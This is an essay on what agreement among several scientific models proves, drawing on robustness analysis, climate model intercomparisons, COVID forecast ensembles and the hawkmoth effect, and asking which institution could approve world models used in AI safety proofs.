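Nobody has an exact model of a crowd, a patient or an economy, so scientists often build several rough models and trust the results they share. Philosophers have argued for sixty years about what such agreement proves. The question matters for a safety proof whenever the main evidence for a premise is that several models support it.

### Useful falsehoods

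The warehouse robot in the proof by Mitsch and colleagues drives on a perfectly flat floor, though no real floor is. Philosophers call a deliberate simplification like this an idealization. Some idealizations only make the mathematics manageable, but a scientist may also leave out a real process to learn how much it contributes.

Nearly every scientific model contains known falsehoods, so *Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2020) proposes asking whether a model is adequate for a purpose instead of whether it is true. For example, a program that forecasts storm surges is adequate if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, using it as they usually do in a climate like today's, would very likely be right about whether the sea will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours. Adequacy therefore depends on the users, their method and the circumstances as well as on the program. Assuming that the robot's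 floor is flat may be adequate for a proof about collisions but not for one about whether shelves stay upright.

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can establish the truth of a model of a natural system. Such systems are open, meaning that their behaviour depends on things that modellers have measured incompletely or left out. A good match with data doesn't settle the matter, because different models can give the same output and two errors can cancel. For example, groundwater moves at a speed of

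v = K·i/n,

where K is how easily the rock lets water through, i is the slope that drives the flow and n is the share of the rock that is open pores. If a model has both K and n twice too high, it will match every measurement of how long the water takes to travel. But the volume of water flowing through each square metre is K·i, so the model will predict twice the real volume.

Oreskes and colleagues were concerned with models used for projects such as the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. An error too small to notice in the historical record could become large over the much longer period such a model had to cover. They concluded that observations can confirm a model only partly. Parker thinks even the idea of partial confirmation can mislead, because people who believe a model has been confirmed may trust its other results too. In the groundwater example, they would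 trust the volumes because the travel times were right.

Oreskes and colleagues' argument against verification, like Fetzer's about programs, rules out only certainty. Their point about cancelling errors is more useful because engineers can act on it by measuring K and n separately.

### A result that survives changed assumptions

The ecologist Richard Levins suggested in 1966 that scientists could find out which results depend on a model's false assumptions by changing those assumptions. If several different models give the same result, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers call this method robustness analysis.

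Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates it with a model of prey, V, and predators, P:

dV/dt = rV − aVP and dP/dt = abVP − mP.

The prey multiply at rate r and the predators die at rate m, while a is how readily predators catch prey and b is how efficiently they turn prey into offspring. Both populations rise and fall in endless cycles, with averages of m/(ab) prey and r/a predators. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the average number of prey goes up, a surprising result called the Volterra principle. Killing fewer of both has the opposite effect, which may explain why predators became more common in the Adriatic Sea when fishing declined during the First World War.

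Suppose a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, and the pesticide changes r from 1 to 0.8 and m from 0.5 to 0.7. The original model lets prey multiply without limit when there are no predators. If the modeller adds a limit of 2,000 prey, the principle still holds, although the endless cycles disappear.

| Model | Before the pesticide | After the pesticide |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on prey | 500 prey, 100 predators | 700 prey, 80 predators |
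| Limit of 2,000 prey | 500 prey, 75 predators | 700 prey, 52 predators |

The principle also holds if each predator can eat only a limited number of prey. Weisberg attributes the principle to a feature that the models share. In each model, the prey's growth rate largely determines the number of predators, and the predators' death rate largely determines the number of prey.

In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models guarantees a conclusion only if at least one of the models is true. If all of them are false, their shared conclusion may be false too. Ten models of the warehouse could differ about the floor, the layout and the shift patterns, but all omit falling shelves and so give the same wrong result, that the robot is harmless.

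Orzack and Sober accept that a result shared by several models is true if one of the models is true. Formal verification relies on this case, since a proof that covers a whole uncertainty set holds in reality if one model in the set is true. But nothing guarantees that a collection of models scientists happen to have built includes a true one.

Levins replied that observations still matter, both to choose the shared core and to test its predictions. Weisberg agrees with Orzack and Sober that robustness analysis doesn't itself confirm anything. It yields a conditional claim that the result will follow if the shared structure is present and nothing interferes. Confidence in that claim comes from the past success of the same mathematics in describing similar systems. To apply the claim to a particular pond, an ecologist still needs evidence that the pond has the structure.

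Jonah Schupbach defends agreement differently, arguing that it counts when a new method rules out a rival explanation. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. One possible explanation was a sexual drive in the pollen, but inorganic grains jiggle too, which ruled this out and supported Einstein's later explanation that molecules were colliding with the grains. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, doubts that this reasoning carries over to models. Suppose several epidemic models predict that a measure will eradicate a disease. The measure's real effectiveness can explain their agreement only if the models can correctly predict whether it works, which is what their users want to find out. Harris argues that Schupbach's account fails whenever the models make incompatible assumptions about the system.

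Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* offers a more modest defence. If modellers show that a result doesn't need a particular false assumption, they have more reason to credit the models' shared core. If data support other results of the same core, some of that support passes to this one. Orzack, Sober and Brian McLoone objected in 2025 that a derivation is a logical truth, which a perfect reasoner would already have known. Lehtinen answers that real modellers do learn from derivations, but grants that this support may never be very strong, and weak support would not be enough for a safety proof.

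### What thirty models are worth

Agreement is also weaker evidence when models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the errors of N models each have variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ²·(1 + (N − 1)·ρ)/N,

so the models are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)·ρ) independent ones. For 30 models with a correlation of 0.5, this is 30/15.5, or about 1.9. Adding more models of the same kind can never bring it above 2.

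The average of these 30 models has a typical error of 0.72σ. Averaging three fully independent methods, each as inaccurate as a single model, would reduce the typical error to 0.58σ. A scientist with 30 similar models may therefore gain more from two new kinds of evidence than from 100 more models.

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, examined how well 24 leading models reproduced the climate of the twentieth century and found that they were equivalent to far fewer than 24 independent models. They also found similarities across all the models, including those from different research centres. Pirtle and colleagues (2010) pointed out that climate scientists often cited agreement between models without having assessed how independent the models were. They found 118 articles that relied on such agreement.

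### How climate scientists compare models

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has organized comparisons of climate models since 1995. Research centres run the same experiments and publish the results in a common format. One experiment maintains pre-industrial conditions, another abruptly quadruples carbon dioxide, and a third simulates the climate since 1850. The sixth round involved 33 groups in 16 countries. Nobody selected the models to cover the range of plausible climates, so the spread of their results isn't an uncertainty set.

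Many of the models also share code. In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, Kuma and colleagues (2023) traced the models' ancestry and found 12 main families. Models in the same family often simulate similar climates. According to the science magazine Eos, the family tree covers 167 models, 114 of them from the third, fifth and sixth rounds of CMIP.

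Agreement between models is most convincing when other evidence supports the part they share. Lloyd (2014), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, describes 14 models that all reproduced late twentieth-century warming when they included greenhouse gases. Physicists have independent evidence of how these gases absorb heat, and models without the added carbon dioxide typically fail to reproduce the warming. This is good evidence about the cause of past warming, but Lloyd distinguishes explaining from predicting. For example, exposure to the measles virus explains every case of measles but doesn't reliably predict who will fall ill.

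Parker called her findings about predictions disappointing in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011). The arguments she examined didn't show that a hypothesis about future climate is likely to be true when today's models agree on it. Corey Dethier, another philosopher, thinks the problem is relying on agreement, not the models themselves, and expects other ways of using the models to be more informative.

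The sixth round of CMIP made this a practical problem. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 °C in the fifth round and from 1.8 to 5.6 °C in the sixth. Several of the new models looked too hot. One of them, CESM2, simulated a last ice age more than 11 °C colder than the pre-industrial climate, much colder than physical traces of that period suggest. Part of the shift between rounds came from counting related models separately. When researchers weighted the models by family, the sixth round's median sensitivity fell by 0.43 °C.

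The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated climate sensitivity in its 2021 report from the physics of individual processes, the warming measured since industrialization, and evidence about ancient climates, rather than averaging the models. Its likely range was 2.5 to 4 °C, compared with 1.5 to 4.5 °C in its previous report. It used this estimate and the observed warming to adjust its projections. In line with Parker's approach, climate scientists gave some models less weight, or none, for future warming but not for some other variables, as *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) notes.

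"Likely" here means a probability of at least 66 percent, so a proof couldn't use even the narrower range as a limit. For the seventh round of CMIP, the organizers chose a smaller set of priority experiments, the Assessment Fast Track, to provide results for the IPCC's next report. They scheduled much of this work for 2026, and the IPCC has yet to assess the results.

### When forecasts fail together

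Epidemic forecasters find out within weeks whether they were right, while climate scientists wait decades. In April 2020, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, working with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, began collecting weekly forecasts from dozens of teams through the COVID-19 Forecast Hub and combining them into an ensemble. The ensemble's death forecasts were more consistently accurate than those of the individual models.

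The reason is easiest to see with a plain average. If f̄ is the average of the forecasts fᵢ and y is the outcome, then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The last term measures how much the forecasts disagree, and averaging helps by exactly that amount. If two teams predict 80 and 130 deaths and 100 people die, the average of 105 is off by only 5. If they predict 130 and 150 and 300 people die, the average is off by 160, and their near-agreement makes the forecast look more reliable than it is.

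Something similar happened in an evaluation of COVID-19 case forecasts by 24 teams from August 2020 to December 2021. While cases were climbing in the winter wave of 2020 and the Delta and Omicron waves, forecast ranges that should have contained the outcome 95 percent of the time did so less than half the time. The ensemble still did better than most of its member models, but those models tended to miss the same turning points, when hospitals most needed a warning.

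### The hawkmoth effect

Small errors in a model's equations could also make long forecasts useless, a problem some philosophers and scientists call the hawkmoth effect. In the better-known butterfly effect, a tiny error in the starting conditions grows until the forecast is worthless. Forecasters can allow for this by running a good model from many starting points and reporting how often each outcome occurs. But if the equations are slightly wrong, those frequencies may be wrong too.

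Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and colleagues gave an example in 2014. A model predicts a population, as a share of its maximum, by the rule

x → 4x(1 − x).

The true rule has a slightly different shape from the model's, but after one step from the same starting point their results never differ by more than about 0.005. If both start at exactly 0.3, both give 0.84 after one step. After ten steps the model predicts 0.04, while the true value is 0.35. Frigg and colleagues showed that the model's probabilities also go wrong within a few steps, so someone who bet by them could lose heavily.

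Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Eric Winsberg replied in 2019 that nobody had shown such cases to be typical. The theorems the argument uses concern whether two systems have the same qualitative behaviour. They don't establish how far or how soon forecasts from two similar models will usually diverge, and an example with one chosen rule can't establish this for a climate model. Climate projections also mostly concern averages over decades, which may change little even when day-to-day weather becomes unpredictable.

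This is a good defence of climate projections, but a safety proof has to cover the worst case unless someone can exclude it. In the example, each step can multiply an earlier error by up to 4 and add 0.005. The error after n steps is therefore at most 0.005·(4ⁿ − 1)/3, which is 0.43 after four steps and 1.7 after five. Since the population is always between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative from the fifth step on. To prove anything about later steps, an engineer would need to know more about how the true rule differs from the model, or take new measurements along the way.

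### Who could approve a world model?

Someone has to decide which models are good enough, and no institution yet does this for safety proofs. Ammann observes that a proof is useful only as far as others are willing to act on it. A regulator who receives a proof from a company needs good reason to believe it applies to the system the company installed. Ammann lists accountability and ways to contest decisions among the open problems, but doesn't name a body that would approve world models.

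The IPCC is the most developed example of experts assessing models that governments rely on. Its 2021 report on physical science had 234 authors, who received more than 78,000 review comments. Separate review editors check that authors deal with the comments, and governments approve the summary line by line. This process makes the result hard to dismiss, but it is slow. The previous report on the subject came out eight years earlier, while an AI system might revise a world model several times a day.

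A forecast hub works much faster because it doesn't need consensus. Teams commit to predictions before the outcome is known, and anyone can score them afterwards. A body for world models could use both methods. A panel could approve a few slowly changing limits, such as a robot's minimum braking power on each type of floor, for a stated use and period. A public record could then show every week how those limits compare with measurements. The panel would have to review a new version of the program only if that version relied on a new limit.

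The IPCC's sea level projections show how dissent can be left out of a range or reported alongside it. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but this range excluded the possibility that ice sheets would begin to flow much faster, because scientists couldn't yet model it well. A brief qualification like this is easily lost when the number is repeated in another report, as happened in the briefings on Columbia. The 2021 report still gave a likely range, but added that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 couldn't be ruled out under very high emissions.

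For safety proofs, dissent should count for even more. If a world model is supposed to permit everything that can happen, one confirmed event outside it proves the model wrong, however many experts approved it. The panel should therefore be able to suspend a model because of a single good measurement. An objection without a measurement is harder to judge. If any member could widen a limit just by imagining something worse, the model would soon permit everything and the proofs would be useless. The panel could ask objectors to describe how the event would happen, then order a test or publish its reasons for rejecting the objection.

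For the warehouse robot, the panel would need brake engineers, people who can check that the formal model matches its description in words, and warehouse floor workers, who are the most likely to know about the oil. The robot's maker should supply evidence but not vote. Complete independence would be difficult, because the people who understand a new technology best often work for the companies that build it. Climate science has a milder form of this problem, since many of the scientists who assess the models also develop them.

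Separate reviewers aren't independent if they all rely on the same AI system or the same test data. The body could pay one team to search for behaviour that the model forbids. That team would have its own sensors and use a different AI system from the one that wrote the model. For a robot's brakes, it could settle many disputes in an afternoon. For an AI system that advises patients, it might have to follow thousands of people for years, and the panel would still have no agreed limit on how patients might react.
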